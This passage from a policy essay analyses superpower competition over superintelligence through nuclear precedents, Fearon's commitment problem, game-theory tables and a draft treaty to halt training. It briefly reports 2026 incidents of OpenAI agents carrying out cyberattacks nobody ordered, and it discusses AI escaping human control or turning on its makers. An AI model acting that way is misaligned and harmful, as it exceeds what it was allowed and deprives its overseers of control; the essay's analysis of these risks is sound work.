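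Washington has since built a coalition that is not limited to democracies. Israel and Qatar joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that protects the supply chains for AI, within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*. Jacob Helberg, who sat on the commission that had called for a Manhattan Project, organises the group. Qatar is a wealthy monarchy with large gas reserves. A coalition that admits countries because they are useful can grow faster than Amodei's, but it gives them no reason to become democratic.

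### Aschenbrenner's two agreements

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner proposes a tight alliance to build superintelligence and a looser bargain with everyone else. His model for the alliance is the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb, never to use it against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain for Google DeepMind; Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain; and NATO and other close allies for their industry. He thinks the allies would also provide useful checks on how the United States used its power.

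In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner models the wider bargain on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, and on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Non-democracies could join. He writes that the United States would make the offer to China and other adversaries only once it was clear that the United States would win decisively, because they would then know that their only option was to negotiate. He wants to make the offer partly because he fears that they might otherwise turn to "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage.

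| Party | Gives up | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Separate control of their researchers, chips and industry; the right to use superintelligence without the others' consent | A share in the project and a say in how its members use it |
| United States and its allies, towards everyone else | Offensive use of superintelligence against countries that join; exclusive enjoyment of its peaceful benefits | A monopoly on building superintelligence; safety rules that apply elsewhere |
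| Other countries, including non-democracies | Their own superintelligence projects; some civilian uses that could also serve as weapons; freedom to deploy AI as they like | Peaceful benefits; a promise that the coalition will not attack them |
| China and other defeated rivals | The same, and with it their chance of catching up | The same, with a guarantee of non-interference in their affairs |

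The exchange is lopsided. The coalition could verify most of what the other countries concede, for example by checking whether a large data centre is training a forbidden model. In return, those countries mainly get a promise about how the coalition will behave when it has weapons nobody else can match.

Even the Quebec Agreement did not last long. Congress did not know about the agreement when it passed the McMahon Act in August 1946, which stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right to a say in American use of the bomb, and in 1952 it tested its own. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958. Secrecy explains part of this, and a Senate-ratified treaty would have been harder to ignore. Still, Britain was the United States' closest ally, and officials in Beijing could reasonably expect a promise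 to China to be less reliable.

### Chips for Peace

A month after Aschenbrenner published his version of the wider bargain, Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI set out another in *Chips for Peace* (2024). He starts from Eisenhower's speech and argues that the United States and its democratic allies could again use a technological lead to promote safety and prosperity. Countries that joined would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing its benefits widely (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and working together to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Export controls on chips are one way to prevent such undercutting.

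The first commitment improves on Aschenbrenner's outline, in which the wider bargain's safety rules apply to the countries that receive the benefits. O'Keefe would have the suppliers accept rules as well.

Chips also suit a conditional bargain better than trained models do. A government that has a model's weights can keep using them after it breaks the agreement, whereas one that has chips needs new ones every few years to keep up, and one that rents chips through the cloud can lose access in a day. Atoms for Peace gave suppliers no comparable way to withdraw what they had provided. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and the United States had supplied with heavy water. Canada could cut off further help, but it couldn't get the plutonium back.

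The more easily the coalition can cut off the benefits, the less a wary government will want to depend on them. A small country with no chip industry may accept that dependence, but China already spends heavily to avoid it.

### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States has tried once before to turn a monopoly on a weapon into a settlement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would control every dangerous step in the production of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. It would inspect the rest and encourage peaceful uses. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

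Baruch's offer was more generous than Aschenbrenner's, because the leader would have given up its own weapons. The Soviet Union still refused, in large part because of the order of the steps. It would have had to admit inspectors and forgo a bomb while the United States kept its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls. Even if the Americans then disarmed as promised, they would have known how to make a bomb, and the Soviets would never have made one. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that governments first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and settle the controls later.

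The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

Stalin might have refused any terms. He had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and his spies had obtained much of the American design. The plan's failure therefore does little to show that a better offer would have worked. It more strongly suggests that a rival who expects to catch up within a few years has little reason to settle. To avoid this, Aschenbrenner would wait to make an offer until China knew it could not catch up. But in 1946 many American officials thought the Soviet Union would need a decade or more to build a bomb, and it took three years.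 A coalition might easily underestimate China in the same way.

The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments across Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. But it may have made Stalin more careful. His forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied Berlin, and Western Europe rebuilt its economies within reach of a much larger Soviet army. Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to the bomb.

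The American nuclear monopoly failed to produce a settlement partly because the United States had very few bombs, about nine in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later. They could have done terrible damage without defeating the Soviet Union. Proponents would reply that a coalition with superintelligence might have a far greater advantage. That is fair, but it also means that the monopoly is not a precedent for their proposal. The monopoly was a limited advantage, and no country has ever had the kind that the proponents have in mind.

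### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty settled

Aschenbrenner relies more on the later arrangement, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for non-proliferation and backed the deal with its military power. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work". In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably a large part of the reason, though not the only one. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they get access to civilian technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

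But the treaty did not settle the contest between the great powers. By 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had the bomb, and the treaty let them keep it. The Soviet Union helped write the text, partly because it wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. Under Aschenbrenner's bargain, China would get the terms that non-nuclear states such as Sweden accepted in 1968, rather than those the Soviet Union accepted.

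Many of the countries that renounced the bomb felt fairly safe without it or had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. China could not count on either. Among the countries that felt less safe, Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is therefore decent evidence that offering benefits, with some pressure, can keep a dangerous technology from spreading to third countries, but poor evidence that a great power would accept permanent inferiority.

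It might be better evidence for cooperation between the rivals. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that the United States and the Soviet Union found a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks the United States and China may have a similar interest in controlling chemical and biological engineering by AI, which would not require either to win the race first. He expects such control to be much harder than nuclear control, because the same research has enormous civilian benefits and inspectors would struggle to tell civilian work from weapons work.

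Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, uses the same precedent against Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei wanted democracies to coordinate regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and deny them to adversaries, with wider participation as a longer-term aspiration. Ryan objects that a biological weapon made with the help of AI would threaten people whether or not their governments belonged to the coalition. He argues that inspectors need access to wherever the risks are, including countries the coalition does not trust, and that governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. He notes that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits. He wants a UN General Assembly process to design verification, and a body beyond any single coalition that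 could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

Ryan is right that a coalition cannot inspect Chinese data centres without China's consent, but neither could a United Nations body. Ten of the commission's 12 members voted for Baruch's plan, but it failed because the Soviet Union was not among them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not a good example of shared authorship either, since the two superpowers wrote most of it and in 1967 presented other governments with identical drafts. Ryan admits that verification is hard in biology, where the United States abandoned a decade of negotiations in 2001. He concludes that governments should start early, which seems sensible under either man's plan.

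### Why a rival should believe the promise

Suppose that China does come to think it will lose, and the coalition promises not to interfere in China's affairs. Once the coalition can disarm China with little loss to itself, nobody can make it keep that promise, and China knows this when it decides whether to sign. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the one making it will later gain by breaking it.

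Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), shows how a commitment problem can lead to war even between governments that understand each other perfectly. War is costly, so there should always be a peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. But if one side is about to become much stronger, it may be unable to commit to that division.

An example adapted from his model, with invented numbers, shows how. Two states divide something worth 1 every year. Each values a gain next year at 90 per cent of the same gain this year, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, but by next year the rising state's new weapons will cut that to 5 per cent. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. Fighting today is therefore worth 5 to the declining state, minus the cost of the war.

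If the declining state keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year the declining state can threaten only a war that it would almost certainly lose. Winning is worth 10, so a 5 per cent chance of winning is worth 0.5. If its losses in the war would be greater than that, the declining state would not fight, and the rising state can take everything. Peace is then worth 1 to the declining state, so it does better to fight today if its losses would be less than 4. Both states would prefer an equal split every year to war, but next year the rising state will have no reason to honour one.

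In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. This makes the coalition's good intentions less reassuring than they sound. A coalition with no wish to conquer China would still have views on Taiwan, trade and human rights, and China would have to give way on them more often. Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914, which might have avoided a preventive attack by promising Austria-Hungary not to press too hard in the Balkans. He thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

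The concession Aschenbrenner wants would make things worse, because it would itself shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism operates in preventive wars and in disputes like this one, where the thing at stake affects future bargaining power. If China closed its superintelligence project, it would lose its best means of resisting the next demand.

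*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence. The author thinks that a country which developed it alone would probably gain a decisive advantage, after which other countries could no longer punish it for breaking earlier treaties. If the winner could somehow guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone, they would do far better to accept its superintelligence than to risk a nuclear war.

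The timing of Aschenbrenner's offer is therefore awkward. If the coalition makes it too early, China may still expect to catch up, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. Once the coalition can disarm China, it no longer needs China's agreement. The offer matters most, and China most needs to believe the promise, in the period between, when China can see that it is losing but can still do serious damage.

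The problem is less severe than it looks in the model. The damage from a nuclear war would far exceed four years' worth of the stakes in almost any dispute, so this logic would probably not lead China to start one, though it might justify something less destructive, such as sabotage. Fearon also warns that the preventive motive seldom causes a war by itself.

He gives a further reason for doubt in his 2025 chapter, where he argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence, so even a large lead would give the United States limited power to coerce China. If he is right, China could believe a promise of non-interference, because it could still retaliate if the United States broke it. But the coalition also could not force China to accept the bargain. China would join only if it wanted the benefits, which the coalition could have offered without winning the race. The plan works as Aschenbrenner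 describes only if the coalition's lead is large enough to make China sign but small enough for China to trust the coalition afterwards.

### Ways to make the promise believable

The coalition could give its guarantees now, while nobody knows who will win. Each side would then have some reason to want the winner restrained, since it might lose. Leaders would also damage their reputations by breaking a public commitment. But an early guarantee still depends on the power to enforce it later. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, whose launch Moscow controlled, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

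In any case, reputation may not help the United States much in Beijing. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments can nearly always find some action that confirms their suspicions. A hostile essay in Current Affairs cites two recent examples, complaining that Amodei wants to give powerful AI to a country whose president had just invaded one sovereign state and was trying to starve another. Mueller adds that promised rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. O'Keefe's chips would work this way for the United States, which could stop supplying them to a country that cheated, but that country would have nothing comparable to withhold if the United States cheated.

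Verification would let China see what American data centres were doing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in that volume, think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so similar and so closely connected that inspectors would have to see both military and economic secrets. Even perfect inspection would show China only whether the coalition was keeping its promise at the time, and discovering a breach would not help China if it had already lost the ability to respond.

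The LessWrong essay suggests two technical remedies: AI that can detect whether leaders are lying when they sign a treaty, and superintelligence that refuses to help its own government overpower other countries. A lie detector would not solve Fearon's problem, since a president can mean a promise that a successor will have good reason to break. Refusal is more promising, because it would restrain the successor too. But China would need to know that the model it had inspected was the one in use, and that the United States had not kept a copy without this restriction.

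The coalition might go further and share control, dividing the digital keys to its most powerful models among several governments so that none could run them alone. If China held a key, it would have the veto that the Soviet Union insisted on keeping in 1946, and few advocates of a democratic lead would accept that. Mueller thinks Beijing might still take some comfort if only allies held the keys, provided it believed that they would restrain Washington. The allies would need real control for that, but the country with the data centres and the engineers could probably train another model without asking them.

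Fearon's 1995 article contains a more radical answer, in which the rising state gives away some of its new strength. European powers used to do something similar when they gained territory and let their rivals take compensating gains. For AI, this could mean sharing the technology or not undermining China's nuclear deterrent. Mueller mentions a version in which the United States deliberately leaves its AI infrastructure open to attack, though he doubts this would be easy with so many data centres in private hands. All of these would make the promise more believable by removing part of the advantage the coalition had raced to get.

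The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar in 1972, when they agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew, as the terms allowed. Fearon thinks the withdrawal contributed to Russia's development of weapons that missile defences cannot stop, including a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon.

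## The objection that racing defeats its own purpose

The case for a lead holds only if there is no better way to be safe. If the United States and China could agree to hold back from superintelligence, and each could verify that the other was complying, neither would need to be ahead. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of such a treaty fanciful. Critics of racing reply that the race would destroy the security it was meant to provide.

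### Why a treaty might not hold

Aschenbrenner objects to a treaty because "breakout", a sudden dash by one party to build the weapons it has promised not to build, would be too easy. A country that cheated during the Cold War would have gained little against the large arsenals of the time, but a few months of secret work on superintelligence could be decisive.

In Situational Awareness he adds that arms control is fragile when technology is changing fast, and gives the naval limits agreed after the First World War as an example. He also thinks that a government that takes AI seriously enough to worry about its safety will be tempted to race, because it will see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good.

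Whether breakout would work depends on how long a cheater needs to build superintelligence, how long the others take to notice, and how long they take to stop it. Suppose the work takes a year, inspectors notice after three months, and other governments can shut the project down within six more. The agreement would survive with three months to spare, but it would fail if the work took only six months. Aschenbrenner argues that a cheater would need little time, but he says almost nothing about detection, where defenders of a treaty put most of their effort.

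### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars*. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he thinks both sides would lose this race if either one finished it, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

Tegmark is unimpressed by most of what companies call alignment. He argues that training a model not to say harmful things is like training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. If a company claims to have a secret plan for controlling AGI, Tegmark says it is lying, because a company with such a plan would benefit from sharing it in case a competitor built AGI first.

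His alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. He thinks it could provide nearly everything people want from AI, including new medicines and safer roads. Governments would license it as they license drugs and aircraft, and developers would have to give quantitative evidence that a product was safe. (Tegmark says a nuclear reactor's yearly risk of a meltdown must be below one in a million.) AGI would have to wait until somebody could meet such a standard, and he thinks a delay of a couple of decades would be worth it.

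Tegmark thinks restraint could start without a treaty, because neither the Chinese Communist Party nor the US government wants a company to build something that would overthrow it. Each country would therefore restrain its own companies out of self-interest, and the two could then press everyone else to do the same.

One online commenter on the essay, who works full time on alignment, thought there were decent plans for controlling AI agents built from language models, so this is "not clearly a suicide race". When another reader offered a plan, Tegmark replied that it contained no proofs, or even numerical limits on the risk. Tegmark and these readers disagree partly about how much assurance is enough. In 2026, OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had ordered. This shows that companies do not fully control systems well short of superintelligence, though the problem may still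 be solvable.

Others objected to the definition of tool AI. If the term means AI that people can control, then "build only tool AI" comes close to "build AI safely", which everybody already favours. It is easy to show that people can control a program that predicts protein shapes, but much harder to show this for a general assistant, which is what most customers want. A capable assistant could also help somebody build AGI.

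The hardest reply for Tegmark to answer is that China may not stop. Suppose that if China builds superintelligence alone, there is a 70 per cent chance that it loses control and everyone dies, and a 30 per cent chance that it dominates the world. If the United States races too, both sides cut corners on safety and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent, but each side now has a 10 per cent chance of winning. An American government would still choose to race if it thought Chinese domination less than half as good as its own victory. Tegmark's conclusion that nobody should race, whatever the other side does, follows only if the chance of keeping control is close to zero or if a government cares little about who wins.

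### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine what else follows from the assumptions of people who want to race, without trying to settle how hard superintelligence would be to control. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that there is no reason to race unless both assumptions hold, but that if they do, the race becomes extremely dangerous in three ways.

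It could start a war. If China understands that an American superintelligence could disarm it, the American project threatens its survival, and it may prefer a limited attack on data centres to certain defeat. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the players who fell behind regularly went to war. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it is not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
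- The United States might hide its progress, which is implausible for a project that needs enormous data centres.
- China might think it has a good chance of winning, but then the race is close and nobody can afford to slow down for safety.

The last of these is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner, because he wants a lead long enough to allow caution, and on this argument a comfortable lead would provoke an attack. China would erase the lead if it stole the research, and would have more reason to use force if it couldn't.

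If AI could give a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every army on earth could defeat its makers. It would probably have to improve very suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene before it was complete. Researchers would then have little time to find out whether the methods that controlled the last system also work on the new one.

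Finally, the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A race would give them this advantage quickly and in secret, so winning it might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman have found a real tension, but their argument is weaker against someone who is unsure whether the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If both governments put the chance at 30 per cent, that may justify spending a great deal to get there first, as insurance, but it is much less likely to justify bombing a nuclear power.

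Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share some of this doubt, although they also oppose racing. They find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking the other over what looks like harmless research, and suspect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see the other's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion.

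### Two kinds of dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. The numbers in this table are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists the American result first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
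| **United States races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both could have had 10 by holding back. A promise to hold back is worthless here unless somebody can enforce it, because each side wants to cheat even when it is sure the other will not.

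Katzke and Futerman think the situation is really a trust dilemma. The next table uses their numbers.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the value of winning alone has changed, from 12 to 2. The United States now prefers to hold back if it is sure that China will too, but it still races if it expects China to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) similarly use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

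The dispute is therefore about whether a government would rather win alone than have everyone hold back. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10, winning safely is worth 12 and a disaster is worth nothing. Winning is then worth less than mutual restraint if the chance of disaster exceeds one in six, or about 17 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. With these numbers, the lower end of his range gives a prisoner's dilemma and the upper end a trust dilemma.

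A government's choice depends on its own estimate of the danger. A president who thinks the danger is 2 per cent will behave as though he were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true figure is 50 per cent. A government that badly wants to dominate its rival will also accept more danger than one that mainly wants to be left alone. The best evidence about which dilemma governments face would therefore be what their leaders privately believe about losing control, and how much they would give up to make restraint last.

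Even in a trust dilemma, each side needs some confidence that the other will hold back, but with Katzke and Futerman's numbers it needs very little. If *q* is the probability that China holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* to the United States and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better if *q* is more than one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This is why they think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

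But that low threshold comes from Katzke and Futerman's assumption that a race between the two is nearly as bad as being overtaken. If mutual racing were worth 5 and winning alone 7, the situation would still be a trust dilemma, but the United States would need to be more than 62.5 per cent sure that China would hold back. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which trust falls short. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, it builds, because losing control is less likely. Inspections would have to bring its estimate of the chance that China will build below 10 per cent for it to hold back.

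### What China appears to want

The congressional commission offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI. Two years later, the case that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence is still weak. Rendall and his colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say that China is not obviously talking or acting in public as if it intends to reach superintelligence first.

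Chinese companies' model releases may be better evidence of the government's views than officials' statements. Zhou Li, in a Chinese essay of September 2026, notes that Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu all released the weights of their leading models that summer. A government that thought a few months' lead would decide the fate of the world would probably not let its companies publish their best models. But a country that is behind has less to lose by publishing, and the government could be keeping a separate project secret.

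Zhou also describes a fierce contest in which every major country sees AI as a way to seize the "commanding heights" of future development, so Americans are not the only ones who talk about competition. But competing for industry and influence is different from racing to build something that could disarm the other side.

China's companies are more ambitious than its official plans. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of the Chinese debate, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If the government shares their view, one of the assumptions behind the Manhattan Trap is wrong about China. That would make a preventive attack less likely but also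 give Beijing less reason to accept a ban.

Official statements on the danger changed noticeably during the autumn. In mid-September China dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering" (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, The Straits Times, 2026). The columnist, Catherine Thorbecke, thought Beijing was more worried that people would use AI to tear society apart. But that month China also issued a new version of its AI safety framework, which lists loss of control among the risks.

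On 16 November an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), published under the name Qing Yuan, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

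The essay still falls short of a change of policy. It may represent only the journal's own view, and it does not propose slowing down. Its remedies, which *Qiushi*'s website republished on 27 November, include keeping AI under human control and drawing red lines that nobody may cross. But because governments are unlikely to agree on everything soon, Qing Yuan would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These projects might build trust, but they would not directly address superintelligence.

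The two governments are at least talking. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global AI regulation and Xi called for safety cooperation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump nevertheless said they had agreed on some joint guardrails. The one specific commitment that US Treasury Secretary Bessent described was that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. Neither side has explained how the military commitment would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi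 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

That commitment matters for the risk of an accidental war, but it would not stop either country from training a superintelligence, since humans could be involved in every military decision until it was ready. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, suggests a more relevant first step in an interview in 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*. He wants the two countries to set common red lines on loss of control and malicious use, starting with a shared system for spotting and responding to AI accidents.

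Calls for cooperation cannot show which dilemma the two countries are in. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, China would want the United States to slow down, and would say so. It would be stronger evidence if either government made a sacrifice, such as admitting inspectors to its data centres, declaring how many chips it had, or capping its own training runs, but neither has done so.

### How talk of a race might start one

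Even if China is not racing now, it might start because Americans keep saying that it is. Rendall and his colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors believe the story, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from looser rules. Rendall and his colleagues compare them to earlier groups that had privileged information, profited from rivalry and exaggerated foreign threats.

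This argument works only if the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. Talk can then decide whether they race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both sides race whatever is said. Suppose that China will hold back if it is at least 62.5 per cent confident that the United States will, and that it is now 70 per cent confident. Then an official American commission calls for a Manhattan Project to win the race, and an American chief executive writes that democracies should use AI to achieve military superiority and an "eternal 1991". If China's confidence falls to 50 per cent, it starts racing, which makes the American claim that it is racing true.

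Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to recognise the importance of AGI on their own. They will see AI doing the work of software engineers and American companies spending trillions on data centres, so he thinks the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort. He has a point, because more careful language could not hide an industry of that size. China's ambitions also predate this debate, since its government announced a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But American speeches about what a victory would be for give Beijing a reason to be afraid, whereas the industry's size shows only that the United States can race.

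Competitive measures may damage trust more than competitive rhetoric does. Qing Yuan blames the loss of trust between the great powers on repeated rounds of export controls and on exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations, and says this has made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessments. The complaint is self-serving, since China wants the chips, but it still points to a problem with using chip controls to gain a lead and then negotiate from strength. The controls reduce the trust that a negotiation would need.

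The United States has also sent mixed signals. Rendall and his colleagues note that it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win a race above all else presumably would not do. They would like the United States to share its safety research with China, even if no treaty is possible. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, because it did not want a Soviet accident. Sharing methods of controlling AI makes sense in either kind of dilemma, so long as they don't also make the rival's models much more capable.

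### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They have drafted an agreement to prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and bring in other countries by offering them security and access to AI, or by imposing sanctions if necessary.

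The agreement limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |

GPT-4 took about 20 times the upper limit, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could go on using existing models.

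To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips were. New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories make them. To find those already in use, governments would combine sales records, intelligence, electricity consumption, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Anybody with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one, so a cheat would need to combine many such groups to reach the upper limit sooner.

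At first, inspectors would need regular physical access to the monitored chips to check that their owners were running old models and not training new ones. The parties would also develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which could reduce the need for visits. Scher and his colleagues do not trust voluntary declarations, because each superpower would assume that the other was hiding something.

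Limits on chips would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. Scher and his colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and governments might have to monitor home computers. So the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating easier to hide. The parties would check this through intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, of whom perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. This is the most intrusive part of the agreement and probably the hardest to verify, because research can be done with far fewer resources than a secret data centre needs.

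Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification. They accept Vaynman and Volpe's point that the military and civilian uses of AI in general are too entangled for arms control, but they think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the very largest data centres. Their view was reasonable in 2024 but is less so now, because companies train their most powerful commercial models in those same data centres, and each model is also a step towards superintelligence. There is no separate military project for inspectors to look for, so a ban would have to stop the ordinary business of the leading AI companies.

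Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the United States would give up its technological lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers over research. They also admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and propose reaching it in stages, starting with measures to increase confidence and openness.

They wrote in November 2025 that the agreement would work if governments adopted it then, but that progress in AI could weaken it. Once AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI, preventing training is no longer enough, and governments would also have to control what people do with existing models. By September 2026 Amodei was saying that AI increasingly helped to build its successors. The easiest time to halt may therefore already have passed, though a halt in 2027 would still be easier than one in 2029.

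The draft also does not fully answer Aschenbrenner's argument. Countries would keep their chips, so a government that broke the agreement could quickly start a forbidden training run. Scher and his colleagues considered eliminating the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version as a compromise, and rely on good verification and determined enforcement to stop a rogue state.

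That seems plausible for a small country. It is much less plausible for the United States or China, which would have most of the chips and run the agreement. If one of them withdrew openly, the other would know at once, but that would not stop the withdrawal. Sanctions would probably take longer to work than the training run would take to finish. The draft also allows the parties to disrupt a forbidden project by other means, so against a superpower the treaty would ultimately depend on a threat of sabotage.

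## The threat of sabotage: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

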